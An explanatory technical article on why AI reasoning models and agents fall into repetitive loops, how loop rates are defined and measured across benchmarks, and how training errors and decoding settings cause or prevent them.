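# Reasoning loops in AI models and agents: causes, detection and prevention

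## What a reasoning loop is

A reasoning loop is a failure in which an AI language model repeats the same text, idea or action without making progress, and does not stop by itself within a reasonable token budget. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Loops are a particular problem in reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before answering. A looping model can use up its whole budget and return no answer, but the user still pays for the computation. Loops also hinder oversight, because people and programs that read a model's reasoning to catch unwanted behaviour learn little from repeated text.

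### An example from a mathematics contest

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a loop at length. OpenThinker-3 1.5B, a small open model, had up to 30,000 tokens to solve Problem I-7 from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. In the problem, the letters A to L are randomly grouped into six pairs. The letters in each pair are put in alphabetical order to make a two-letter word, and the six words are then listed alphabetically. The problem asks for the probability that the last word contains G.

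The model first found the right expression for the number of possible pairings, 12!/(2⁶ × 6!), which comes to 10,395. It started to repeat itself when it turned to how two letters make a word. It worked out whether the pair (D, C) gives "DC" or "CD", then went over it again. It stopped repeating itself on this point for a while, restated the goal of the problem several times, and moved on to the pairs that include G. There it returned to a fact it had already established, that a word is its two letters in alphabetical order. Its sentences grew more and more alike until they repeated word for word, and it never left the loop.

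The small model needed to notice that if the last word is to contain G, no pair can consist of two letters from H to L, because such a word would come after any word containing G. Pipis and colleagues tested whether the text written so far had made that step unreachable. They cut the trace just before the final loop and had a larger model, QwQ-32B, continue from there five times. None of its continuations looped. They came in two versions, one with the correct answer and one that missed a case. The small model looped in all five of its own continuations from the same point.

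The team then drew 50 more varied continuations from each model and had GPT-5 check whether each contained at least one of the key insights. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the larger model's continuations did, compared with 1 of the smaller model's. Progress was therefore possible from that point, but the smaller model rarely made it. The gap is wide, although the test covered only one problem and used another model as the grader.

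### How a model chooses its next token

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the question and its own earlier output. A decoding rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

The table below uses made-up numbers. In this example, the model has just repeated that a word is two letters in order, and only four tokens could begin the next sentence.

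| Next token | Model's probability | Greedy decoding | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Therefore | 0.20 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Now | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Alternatively | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "So". Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. The program divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises "So" from 0.60 to 0.85. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales. With p at 0.9, the first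 three tokens stay because their probabilities add up to 0.95, and "Alternatively" is discarded.

If "So" tends to open another restatement while "Alternatively" tends to open a new approach, the decoding rule affects whether the model moves on. Greedy decoding never chooses the less likely token, however often the same situation recurs. But the rule does not change what the model has learned, and a model that assigned "Alternatively" a probability of 0.70 would move on under any of these settings.

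### How developers make reasoning models

One method is distillation. A strong model, the teacher, writes solutions to many problems, and developers train a smaller model, the student, on them. At each position, training raises the probability the student gives to the teacher's token. The student therefore learns to imitate whole chains of thought, including the false starts and rechecks as well as the steps that solved the problem. OpenThinker-3 1.5B is such a student, and its teacher is QwQ-32B, which continued its trace without looping.

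The other method is reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answer of each, and training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable. Developers need a way to check the answers but don't have to supply worked solutions. They often train a model by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning.

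### Agents, harnesses and monitors

An agent is a model that acts over many steps by calling tools, such as a web search or a command line, and reading what they return. A model by itself only produces text, so a separate program, called the harness, carries out the calls. According to Joshi (2026) in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, performs the requested actions, sends back the results, and repeats until the work is done. Anthropic uses "harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably, whereas Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions, tool descriptions and output format that the model follows.

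Every agent normally runs in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) attributes the fault to the lack of an effective limit on this cycle, such as a cap on turns, time or spending. Such a limit eventually stops a stuck agent, but the agent can still waste every turn until then.

A monitor is a person or model that reads an agent's reasoning, its actions, or both to catch unwanted behaviour. A monitor that sees only one of these can miss a loop that occurs only in the other.

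### The kinds of loop

In a verbatim loop, a model repeats exactly the same words. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which often fail this way on long factual lists. A request for every episode of the television series *The Wire* could end with "S1E6: The Detail ... no." or another short phrase repeated until the output limit. In a similar failure, the list numbering continues but the entry stays the same. Asked to name the 88 constellations, the smallest Gemma 4 model in the study got most of the first 47 right, then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41. A search for exactly repeated lines would miss this because each line has a different number.

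Verbatim loops can occur even when the problem is not hard. Pipis and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models often reached an answer, presented it, then continued indefinitely with sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

A numerical loop is a verbatim loop made of digits. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from a statement loop, in which whole sentences recur. They found numerical loops in every type of model they tested, but statement loops mainly in reasoning models. Repeated digits are hard to judge because some correct answers also repeat. One of their test problems is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer has 700 zeros after the decimal point.

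In a semantic loop, the model repeats the same idea in different words. The contest example began this way, with a dozen phrasings of one fact about alphabetical order. Another trace from Pipis and colleagues, on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, shows a longer cycle in which the model made a mistake, ran into a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake, several times in a row. Semantic loops can turn into verbatim ones. Duan and colleagues grouped the sentences of looping traces by the model's internal state at each sentence, and found that the model was cycling among the same few groups while its wording still varied, before exact repetition began.

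Agents can also get stuck in action loops, in which they repeat the same tool call or cycle among a few. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. It ran the search three times without marking anything, so it got the same coordinates each time.

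Papers define action loops differently. Chen and colleagues count a call as looping if the same call with the same arguments has returned the same result at any earlier point in the run, so a single repeat is enough, even if the agent then recovers. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) requires the same call on three or more turns in a row, so its rule would miss an agent that alternates between two useless calls. Neither rule is designed for longer cycles. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) is, and counts any sequence of at least three actions that appears twice in a trial.

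Loops of thought and action often occur together. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* describes an agent that concluded its tools were not responding and tried to give up. Giving up was also a tool call, and the agent kept repeating that it intended to stop.

Sources use the term "doom loop" for different behaviours. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, uses it for a verbatim loop, in which a span of text repeats until the budget runs out. Lazaridis and colleagues use "doom looping" for a semantic loop, in which a model rephrases and corrects one uncertain fact for thousands of tokens without settling it. A tool that detects verbatim loops may miss semantic ones.

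### Long reasoning and useful rechecking

A long chain of thought is not necessarily a loop. Pipis and colleagues found that at higher temperatures, the OpenThinker-3 students largely stopped looping but still wrote considerably longer chains of thought than their teacher. This is inefficient, but the reasoning does end. Some repetition is also harmless. A long calculation may contain the same expression, such as (33/(2√14))y, a dozen times because each line needs it. When the team tried a looser test for loops, nearly all the additional cases they inspected were harmless repetition of this kind.

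Rechecking is harder to distinguish from looping, because good reasoning also goes back over its own steps. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) offers a workable criterion by treating reasoning as a search in which the model follows a line of reasoning, finds it wrong, and resumes from an earlier point. Going back is useful if the model then tries something else. A reasoning loop, on this account, is a repeated return to a starting point that the model has already found to be wrong. According to the paper, these returns waste effort but do not always prevent success.

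Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction for actions. They do not count a repeated call as a loop if it returns a new result. By this definition, an agent that checks every minute whether a long job has finished is not in a loop once the answer changes. Until then, a detector that uses only calls and results cannot distinguish it from a stuck agent.

### From GPT-2 to reasoning models

Language models produced repetitive text before reasoning models existed. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had OpenAI's GPT-2 continue passages from web pages by up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended in a phrase that occurred at least three times in a row. This was true of 73.66% of continuations under greedy decoding and 0.28% of human-written text. With beam search, a related method that looks for the most probable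 text as a whole, GPT-2 continued a story about unicorns by repeating the name of the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México. Sampling from the full list of probabilities removed the repetition but produced incoherent text. The team proposed top-p as a compromise, and it reduced repetition to 0.36% at a p of 0.95.

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found the same weakness using another measure. In greedy output, 43% of the short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Increasing model size did not eliminate the problem, since *Improving Open-Ended Text Generation via Adaptive Decoding* (2024) found significant repetition in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model under greedy decoding.

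The problem then eased in instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow users' requests. Pipis and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger models and better training data, citing earlier work that linked repetition in a model's output to repetition in its training text. In their own tests, several instruction-tuned models looped very little, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did loop.

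Severe looping returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues suggest that chains of thought are prone to it because they contain many steps that return to earlier points, such as restating, checking and starting over. Most providers came to recommend a fairly high temperature for these models to avoid loops. The problem has persisted beyond the first generation of reasoning models. *Jais 3*, from November 2026, describes a separate training stage against loops for all six of its models, from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues found action loops in agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

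### What starts a loop and what keeps it going

In the contest example, the small model first returned to an easy fact when it needed to take a hard step. Pipis and colleagues look for the cause in learning errors, which are differences between the probabilities a model learned and those in its training data. Later, repeated sentences filled the text from which the model predicted its next token. Repetition tends to make further repetition more probable, so the original difficulty may no longer matter much by then.

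Several research groups now distinguish how a loop starts from why it persists. Duan and colleagues analyse the two stages separately. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) examines only when a model that has already repeated itself can still escape. Remedies also differ by stage. Changing the decoding rule can help a model escape a loop without teaching it the step it lacked, while better training can make loops rarer without making the remaining ones easier to escape.

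## Measuring how often a model loops

A model's loop rate is the share of its outputs that contain a loop under a stated definition. Tests of the same model can give very different rates. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made in early 2025 by distilling its larger model, R1, into one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Pipis and colleagues found loops in 49% of its answers to AIME problems under greedy decoding. Duan and colleagues found loops in 7% of its AIME answers at a temperature of 0.6 and in none at 1.0. They also tested it on problems chosen to provoke loops, and it looped in 92% of its answers at a temperature of 0.1. A loop rate therefore means little without the prompts, decoding settings, token budget and definition behind it.

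### The measuring procedure

The prompts should resemble the work the model will do, because loop rates vary greatly between tasks. Chen and Wang ran Qwen3-4B at its developers' recommended settings. It never looped when asked for prose but looped in 21% of outputs when asked for structured text such as tables, logs and data files. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 7% and 16%. Lazaridis and colleagues tested the Gemma 4 models on six prompts and found loops in 46 of 384 outputs (12%). All 46 came from four prompts that reworded requests already known to cause loops. The other two prompts, which asked for the US states and the chemical elements, produced none in 128 outputs.

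The tester then fixes the decoding settings, ideally matching those that users will have, and records any repetition penalty. A short token budget can end an output before a loop begins. The main Gemma 4 tests stopped at 1,536 tokens. With budgets of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the two larger models often fell into semantic loops on difficult factual prompts.

At any temperature above 0, a model can loop on a prompt in one run and not in the next, so each prompt needs several outputs. Extra outputs can't replace extra prompts, though, because outputs from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. When Lazaridis and colleagues accounted for this, their evidence that a repair had reduced looping became too weak to establish an effect for any single model. Repeated runs add even less under greedy decoding because they are nearly identical.

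A program can apply the definition to every output, but people should read a sample of both the outputs it flags and those it doesn't. Lazaridis and colleagues had people label 81 outputs in a blinded check of their detector. According to these readers, 88% of the outputs it flagged were loops (its precision), and it caught 82% of the loops they found (its recall). Readers should pay most attention to unflagged outputs that used up the whole budget, because missed loops are most likely to be among them.

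### Three definitions applied to one output

Pipis and colleagues count an output as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. In *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026), Liquid AI, a developer of small models, requires a section that repeats at least 4 times over at least 60 characters. Chen and Wang require a span of at least 4 tokens to occur at least 5 times in a row and cover at least 60 tokens in total.

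Suppose a model is adding a column of numbers. It writes "Wait, let me check the last sum again." five times, then gives the correct total and stops. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the sentence has 10 tokens and 38 characters. Five copies have 50 tokens and, with the spaces between them, 194 characters.

Liquid AI's rule flags this output. Chen and Wang's rule does not, because the repeated text is 10 tokens too short. The output also falls well short of the threshold in Pipis and colleagues' rule, because a 30-token sequence spans three copies of the sentence and so appears only three times in five copies. The table shows what happens if the model writes more copies before it stops.

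| Copies of the sentence | Four times over 60 characters | Five in a row over 60 tokens | 30 tokens, 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Loop | No loop | No loop |
| 6 | Loop | Loop | No loop |
| 21 | Loop | Loop | No loop |
| 22 | Loop | Loop | Loop |

In every row the model recovers and answers, so a strict definition might not count any of these outputs as looping. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) uses such a definition, labeling an output as persistently looping only if the text keeps recurring and the output reaches the token limit.

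The 30-token rule is not always the strictest, because it counts repeats that are not next to each other. If a model copies the same 40-token summary of a problem before each of 20 different attempts, the 30-token rule flags it but Chen and Wang's rule does not, because new text separates the copies. The 30-token rule misses long cycles. A model that repeats a 2,000-token argument until it exhausts a 30,000-token budget can produce only 15 copies, which is too few for the rule to flag. None of the three rules detects a model that makes the same check in new words each time.

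### The survey of open models on AIME

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models, all from the first half of 2025, on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. They drew 20 outputs per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1.0, or 1,200 outputs per model at each temperature. They capped each output at 30,000 tokens and applied no repetition penalty.

All nine models looped at low temperatures, and looping decreased as the temperature rose. The table gives six models' looping rates under greedy decoding, using the team's chosen definition of looping and two alternatives. The first three are DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, and QwQ-32B is the teacher of the two OpenThinker3 models.

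| Model | 30 tokens, 20 times | 30 tokens, 60 times | 10 tokens, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 41% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% | 84% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 9% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 3% | 49% |

Within each family, smaller models looped more. The students also looped more than their teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of outputs, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B, and the team attributes this gap to learning errors. The other three models, a distilled Llama 8B and two versions of Phi-4-reasoning, looped in 43% to 54% of outputs.

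The definition of a loop can change the measured rate more than the choice of model does. The loosest rule in the table raises QwQ-32B's rate from 4% to 49%, mostly because it also counts harmless repetition.

The order of models within each family is the same in all three columns, but comparisons between families are less reliable. Under the team's definition, which requires 20 appearances, the 32B distilled Qwen model loops more often than OpenThinker3-1.5B (37% against 30%). With a threshold of 60, the order reverses (22% against 27%). A small difference between two unrelated models may therefore come from the choice of threshold.

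The team ranked each contest's 15 problems by how often a model solved them at a temperature of 0.8, then compared the five hardest and five easiest from each of the four contests. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. The other models also looped more on hard problems, except the Phi-4 reasoning models, which often loop after finding the answer.

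The team repeated part of the survey on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Smaller models again looped more than larger ones, and student models looped more than their teacher, so the pattern is not limited to contest mathematics.

### LoopBench

Duan and colleagues noticed that loops were common in long exact calculations and in puzzles that require a model to keep track of many steps. They built LoopBench from seven such tasks, with 100 items each. Three are arithmetic: square roots, long division, and finding roots by Newton's method, which improves a guess step by step. The others are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, route planning on a grid with obstacles, and logic puzzles in which people deduce hidden numbers from what others know. They used GPT-5 to generate the items and instructed the tested model to show every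 step.

The benchmark reports the two loop types separately. An output has a numerical loop if a group of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens in total, and a statement loop if a sentence or block of sentences recurs more than a set number of times. The team chose 500 because no item was supposed to need more than 500 digits. But if each of a model's tokens holds one digit, the correct answer to the square-root problem with 700 zeros would count as a loop.

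The table shows selected results. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty, and the closed ones ran at their providers' default settings. All except Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reasoned before answering.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | LoopBench total | AIME 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
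| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 24.3% | 5.8% | 30.1% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.7% | 8.7% | 22.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 0% |

QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B did not loop on any AIME problem but looped on about 30% of LoopBench. The difference is partly due to the tasks, since an AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000 and never requires hundreds of digits. It is also partly due to the size of the test, since AIME 2025 has 30 problems and each loop moves the rate by 3.3 percentage points. A model that looped on 10% of such problems would still have about a 4% chance of showing no loops in 30 outputs.

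Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rates among the closed models. Other models the team tested through their makers' services, including ones from ByteDance and Xiaomi, looped on 12% to 23% of items when reasoning. The gap between open and closed models is hard to interpret because the decoding settings differed.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between model size and looping. This seems to contradict the AIME survey, but counting statement loops and numerical loops separately largely explains the difference. From Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B, statement loops fell from 10.4% to 4.3%, as the survey would suggest, while numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%, so the total hardly changed. Statement loops also became rarer with size in the distilled Qwen models.

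LoopBench uses tasks picked because they tend to cause loops, so its rates are not estimates of how often users will encounter loops. It is better suited to comparing models, or versions of one model, under identical settings.

### Rates for models from 2026

The AIME survey and LoopBench cover only models from 2025 or earlier, but newer small and mid-sized open models still loop. Liquid AI reported loops in 10.2% of outputs on hard mathematics and coding prompts for an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B, and in 22.9% for Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. On the six Gemma 4 prompts, the smallest model (E2B) looped least, at 6%, compared with 19% for E4B, 9% for the 26B model and 14% for the 31B model. Chen and Wang found loops in 233 of 1,780 outputs (13%) from three models at recommended settings, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 2026.

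The measured loop rate for Qwen3.5-4B varies with both the prompts and the detector. Lazaridis and colleagues ran the model on 400 prompts from a collection that Liquid AI designed to provoke loops. Liquid AI's detector flagged 181 outputs (45%), about twice the rate that Liquid AI reported on its own test prompts. Lazaridis and colleagues' own detector flagged only 74 of the same outputs (18.5%). It checks for a unit of 5 to 40 tokens that repeats exactly at the end of the output, or for at least four consecutive lines with the same content, so it can miss longer repeated passages.

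### Overruns, semantic loops and requested repetition

The easiest way to estimate a loop rate is to count outputs that reach the token limit, but some of those contain no loop. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, measured the difference. They tested seven open models from 2025 on a range of coding tasks, with greedy decoding and a 32,000-token budget. Their program took the last 64 characters of each chain of thought, found where they had previously appeared, and followed the repeating pattern backwards. It recorded a loop if the pattern covered at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles.

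Of the outputs that ran out of budget while still reasoning, 94% contained a detected loop, so an overrun was a fairly good sign of looping for most of the models. The exception was OLMo3-7B, at 62%. Counting all of its overruns as loops would have raised its total by about 60%, though some of the extra ones may have been semantic loops that the program could not detect. Length alone is a much worse sign, since 99% of the outputs that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still gave an answer contained no detected loop.

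An output with no detected loop may still be unfinished. After Lazaridis and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-4B with Liquid AI's method, neither detector found a loop in any of the 400 outputs, but only 189 of them ended on their own. Test results should therefore include the share of outputs that finish as well as the loop rate.

Some of the unfinished outputs may be semantic loops. In the longer Gemma 4 runs, some outputs kept rephrasing remarks such as "I must be hallucinating" until the budget ran out, and the detector did not flag them. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* counts repeated returns to a step already found to be wrong, whatever the wording. Among failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems, such returns occurred in 83% of greedy outputs from the 1.5B distilled Qwen model and 52% from the 7B model. With top-p sampling, the rates were 48% and 38%. These rates are not comparable with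 the survey's 76% and 49% because they exclude successful attempts. Identifying a return to a rejected step also takes more judgement than counting repeated tokens.

Detectors make the opposite error when a user asks for repetition. If a user asks for a 10-token sentence to be written 50 times, all three rules would flag the correct answer. Chen and Wang tested requests for exact repetition separately, and their models completed more than 90% of them at default settings. Testers should either exclude such prompts from a loop test or compare the number of repeats with the number requested.

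### Loops and test scores

An output that loops until it reaches the token limit usually gets no credit, so a low score can reflect looping more than a lack of ability. When Liquid AI reduced the loop rate of its early LFM2.5-2.6B from 10.2% to 1.4%, the model's scores rose on every evaluation it reported. Liquid AI attributes the whole gain to reduced looping, because the training changed the model's preferences only at the token where each loop began and taught it no new mathematics or programming.

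Twist and colleagues found similar evidence without retraining. They cut off the reasoning of CodeReason-7B, an NVIDIA coding model, after a moderate number of tokens and made it answer. The share of tasks it solved rose by almost 20 percentage points on average.

Looping can also distort comparisons between settings. Before the retraining, the Liquid AI model scored better at higher temperatures, where it looped less. Afterwards, it scored best at low temperatures.

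Reporting the score on finished outputs alongside the overall score helps but does not fully correct for loops. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, loops on 30 and solves 49 of the other 70. It scores 49% overall and 70% on the problems it finished. Since most models loop more on hard problems, it would probably have solved fewer than 70% of the 30 it looped on, so its score without loops would fall between 49% and 70%. For the Phi-4 reasoning models, which loop more on easy problems, even the score on finished problems could be too low.

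## Finding the cause in training: steps the model has not learned

A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop about as often as its teacher. In the AIME survey, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped far more often than its teacher, so most of its loops probably come from learning errors. Pipis and colleagues propose two ways such errors cause loops. They tested both on small models trained from scratch on an artificial task, where they knew the correct probability of every move.

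### A hard step beside an easy one

Suppose the teacher's solutions often reach a point where they either take the next step or restart, for example by restating the goal. The correct next step differs from problem to problem, but the restart is much the same in all of them. A student that can't identify which step a problem needs must still assign a probability to each possible step.

Proposition 3.1 in the paper derives these probabilities. The training data contain n equally common kinds of context. In a context of kind i, the data show the correct forward step aᵢ with probability 1 − p and an easy action a₀, which is the same in every context, with probability p. The student cannot distinguish the n kinds, so it must use the same probabilities in all of them. The best fit to the data gives the easy action probability p and each forward step probability (1 − p)/n.

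The proof is short. Training minimises the average of −log q, where q is the probability the student gives to the action in the data. For this student, the average is

−p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ).

Given that the probabilities must add up to 1, the minimum is where each one is proportional to its coefficient. One coefficient is p and the other n are each (1 − p)/n. These already add up to 1, so the probabilities equal the coefficients. A student that cannot use the context therefore learns how often each action occurs overall. The easy action makes up a share p of all the examples, while each forward step makes up only (1 − p)/n because it is correct in just one of the n contexts.

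The table applies this to a teacher that advances with probability 0.7 and restarts with probability 0.3.

| Forward steps the student can't tell apart | Probability of each | Probability of restarting | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | The correct step |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | One of the two steps |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.30 | Restart |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.30 | Restart |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.30 | Restart |

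Greedy decoding with the teacher's own probabilities would always advance. With five indistinguishable steps, the student splits the probability of advancing among them, so each step becomes less likely than restarting, even though the student gives restarting no more probability than the teacher does. Under greedy decoding, the student therefore restarts every time it returns to the same point.

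Raising the temperature makes the student restart less often, but it does not favour the correct step over the four wrong ones, because all five are equally likely at every temperature. At a temperature of 1, the student restarts 30% of the time, takes the correct step 14% of the time and takes a wrong one 56% of the time.

In a language model, an "action" is a short run of tokens that performs one reasoning step. Training on single tokens also fits the probabilities of these runs, so the proposition applies to language models too. Real students can usually tell the options apart to some degree, but Pipis and colleagues argue that partial confusion has a similar effect. They call the resulting behaviour risk aversion. Risk aversion also requires training text with many restarts to imitate, as chains of thought have.

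### The star-graph experiment

To test the idea, the team adapted a path-finding puzzle that Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024. Each puzzle is a shuffled list of one-way connections between numbered nodes. A start node leads to a central node, the root, where five branches begin. Each branch is four nodes long, and the goal is the last node of one branch. The model reads the list, the start and the goal, then writes a route.

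Only the choice at the root is hard, because every other node on the path to the goal has a single connection leading forward, which the model can look up. To choose the correct branch at the root, the model would have to trace the connections back from the goal. The team's model, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters, was large enough to represent this solution, but standard training tends not to produce it.

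The model was trained on two million example walks. At each node, a walk moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, a perfect learner would go straight to the goal. A learner that couldn't tell the branches apart would split the 0.7 evenly among them at the root, giving each a probability of 0.14. Restarting would then be the most likely step, so the learner would loop between the start and the root indefinitely.

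The trained model looped heavily at low temperatures. At 0.2, it jumped from the root back to the start an average of 6.16 times per walk and reached the goal in 19.83% of walks, about the rate expected from guessing one of the five branches. Accuracy stayed near that level at higher temperatures, probably because the example walks never entered a wrong branch, so the model had no examples of returning from one.

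The team therefore trained another model on exploratory walks. At the root, these walks took the correct branch with probability 0.5, took another branch with probability 0.2, and restarted with probability 0.3. At a temperature of 1, the model reached the goal in 72.25% of walks. Sampling let it escape its loops, but its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, 2.74 times the 24.6 tokens a perfect learner would need, because it had not learned which branch to choose.

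Shortening each branch from four nodes to two made the choice at the root learnable. A model of the same size then solved nearly every puzzle at all temperatures and did not loop under greedy decoding. The shorter puzzles also had a restart probability of 0.3, so frequent restarts in the training data are not enough to cause loops if the model can learn the correct next step.

### Small errors that persist

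The second mechanism can operate without a hard step. Sometimes several approaches are equally reasonable, and a good reasoner would try one, then another. The team represented this with walks that chose one of the five branches at random, followed it to its end, and restarted if the goal was not there. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2.

The trained model gave each branch a probability close to 0.2, but its small errors were similar each time it returned to the root, so the same branch tended to stay slightly ahead. Greedy decoding always takes the leading branch, however small the lead, so the model kept going back to branches that had already failed. It reached the goal in 44.43% of walks. A model that always chose the same branch would reach it in 20% of walks, and one that tried each branch once would always reach it.

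Pipis and colleagues measured this persistence by comparing the model's predictions on consecutive visits to the root. The most probable next token was the same in 80.46% of pairs, and the second most probable was the same in 60.29%. If each visit produced an independent random ranking of the five branches, both figures would be about 20%. The model copying its previous choice cannot directly explain why the second most probable token persisted, because greedy decoding never selects that token.

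Raising the temperature works much better against these errors than against a hard step. At a temperature of 1, the model's walks averaged 29.56 tokens, close to the training walks' average of 29.92.

A change to the training data also removed the loops. In the new walks, a branch's probability fell by 0.1 once the walk had visited it, and the unvisited branches shared that 0.1. After the first visit, the visited branch had a probability of 0.1 and the other four had 0.225 each. A model trained on these walks solved every puzzle under greedy decoding and never entered the same branch twice.

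This result comes from the latest version of the paper, which corrects an error in how the synthetic experiments handled padding, the filler that makes training sequences equal in length. In the earlier version, the same change in the data only weakened the loops, and the top prediction still agreed on 61.6% of consecutive visits. That version presented this as evidence that the tendency to repeat errors survives training data that work against it. The corrected experiment does not support that interpretation and strengthens the case for including untried approaches in training text. The paper does not test this remedy on a full-size reasoning model.

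The two mechanisms can also combine. In another test, the puzzle had ten branches, and the training walks took the correct one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. Suppose the student enters a wrong branch and returns. It can now recognise that branch from its own output, and it assigns the branch a probability of 0.125, as it learned from the training walks. It still can't distinguish the other nine, so it divides the remaining 0.875 among them, about 0.097 each. The branch that just failed is therefore the most probable choice. Under greedy decoding, the student entered its most visited branch an average of 16.89 times per walk and solved 15.0% of the puzzles. At a temperature of 1, it solved 79.8%.

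OpenThinker3-1.5B's attempt at the problem about numbers divisible by 22 looks similar. The model made the same mistake each time it restarted. Pipis and colleagues cut the text where the model first reached a contradiction, then drew 50 continuations each from the model and its teacher at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 graded the continuations and judged that all 50 of the teacher's fixed the mistake, compared with 19 of the student's.

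These traces fit the proposed mechanisms but don't prove that those mechanisms caused the loops. The team could list every move and its correct probability in a puzzle, but in real reasoning the same step can take many forms, and several causes may act at once.

### Impasses and words such as "Wait"

Duan and colleagues studied the text just before a loop rather than training. They conclude that loops begin at an impasse, where the model can't find a solution but keeps trying. In the outputs they examined, statement loops often followed remarks such as "This is getting too complicated" and repeated proposals to try another approach.

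The researchers compared 50 looping outputs with 50 that did not loop, counting words such as "Wait", "But" and "Maybe" at the start of sentences. The model is typically uncertain at these words, with its probability spread over many possible tokens. The words were most frequent just before exact repetition began. At that point, the model's attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next, was also unusually concentrated on them. The researchers conclude that this concentration drives statement loops.

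Bursts of these words come before loops, but the evidence does not show that they cause them. A model that has not learned the next step would probably write "Wait" and "But" more often anyway, because these words appear in its training text when a line of reasoning fails. On this reading, the two papers describe the same event. The impasse occurs where the model gives the correct step too little probability, and "Wait" begins the easy restart.

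Blocking words such as "Wait" would help separate the two explanations. If the missing step is the cause, a model without "Wait" should find another way to restart. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes a method that blocks such words during generation, using a list of 15 common ones drawn from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. It reports more efficient reasoning with acceptable performance, but shorter reasoning does not necessarily mean fewer loops, so the question remains open.

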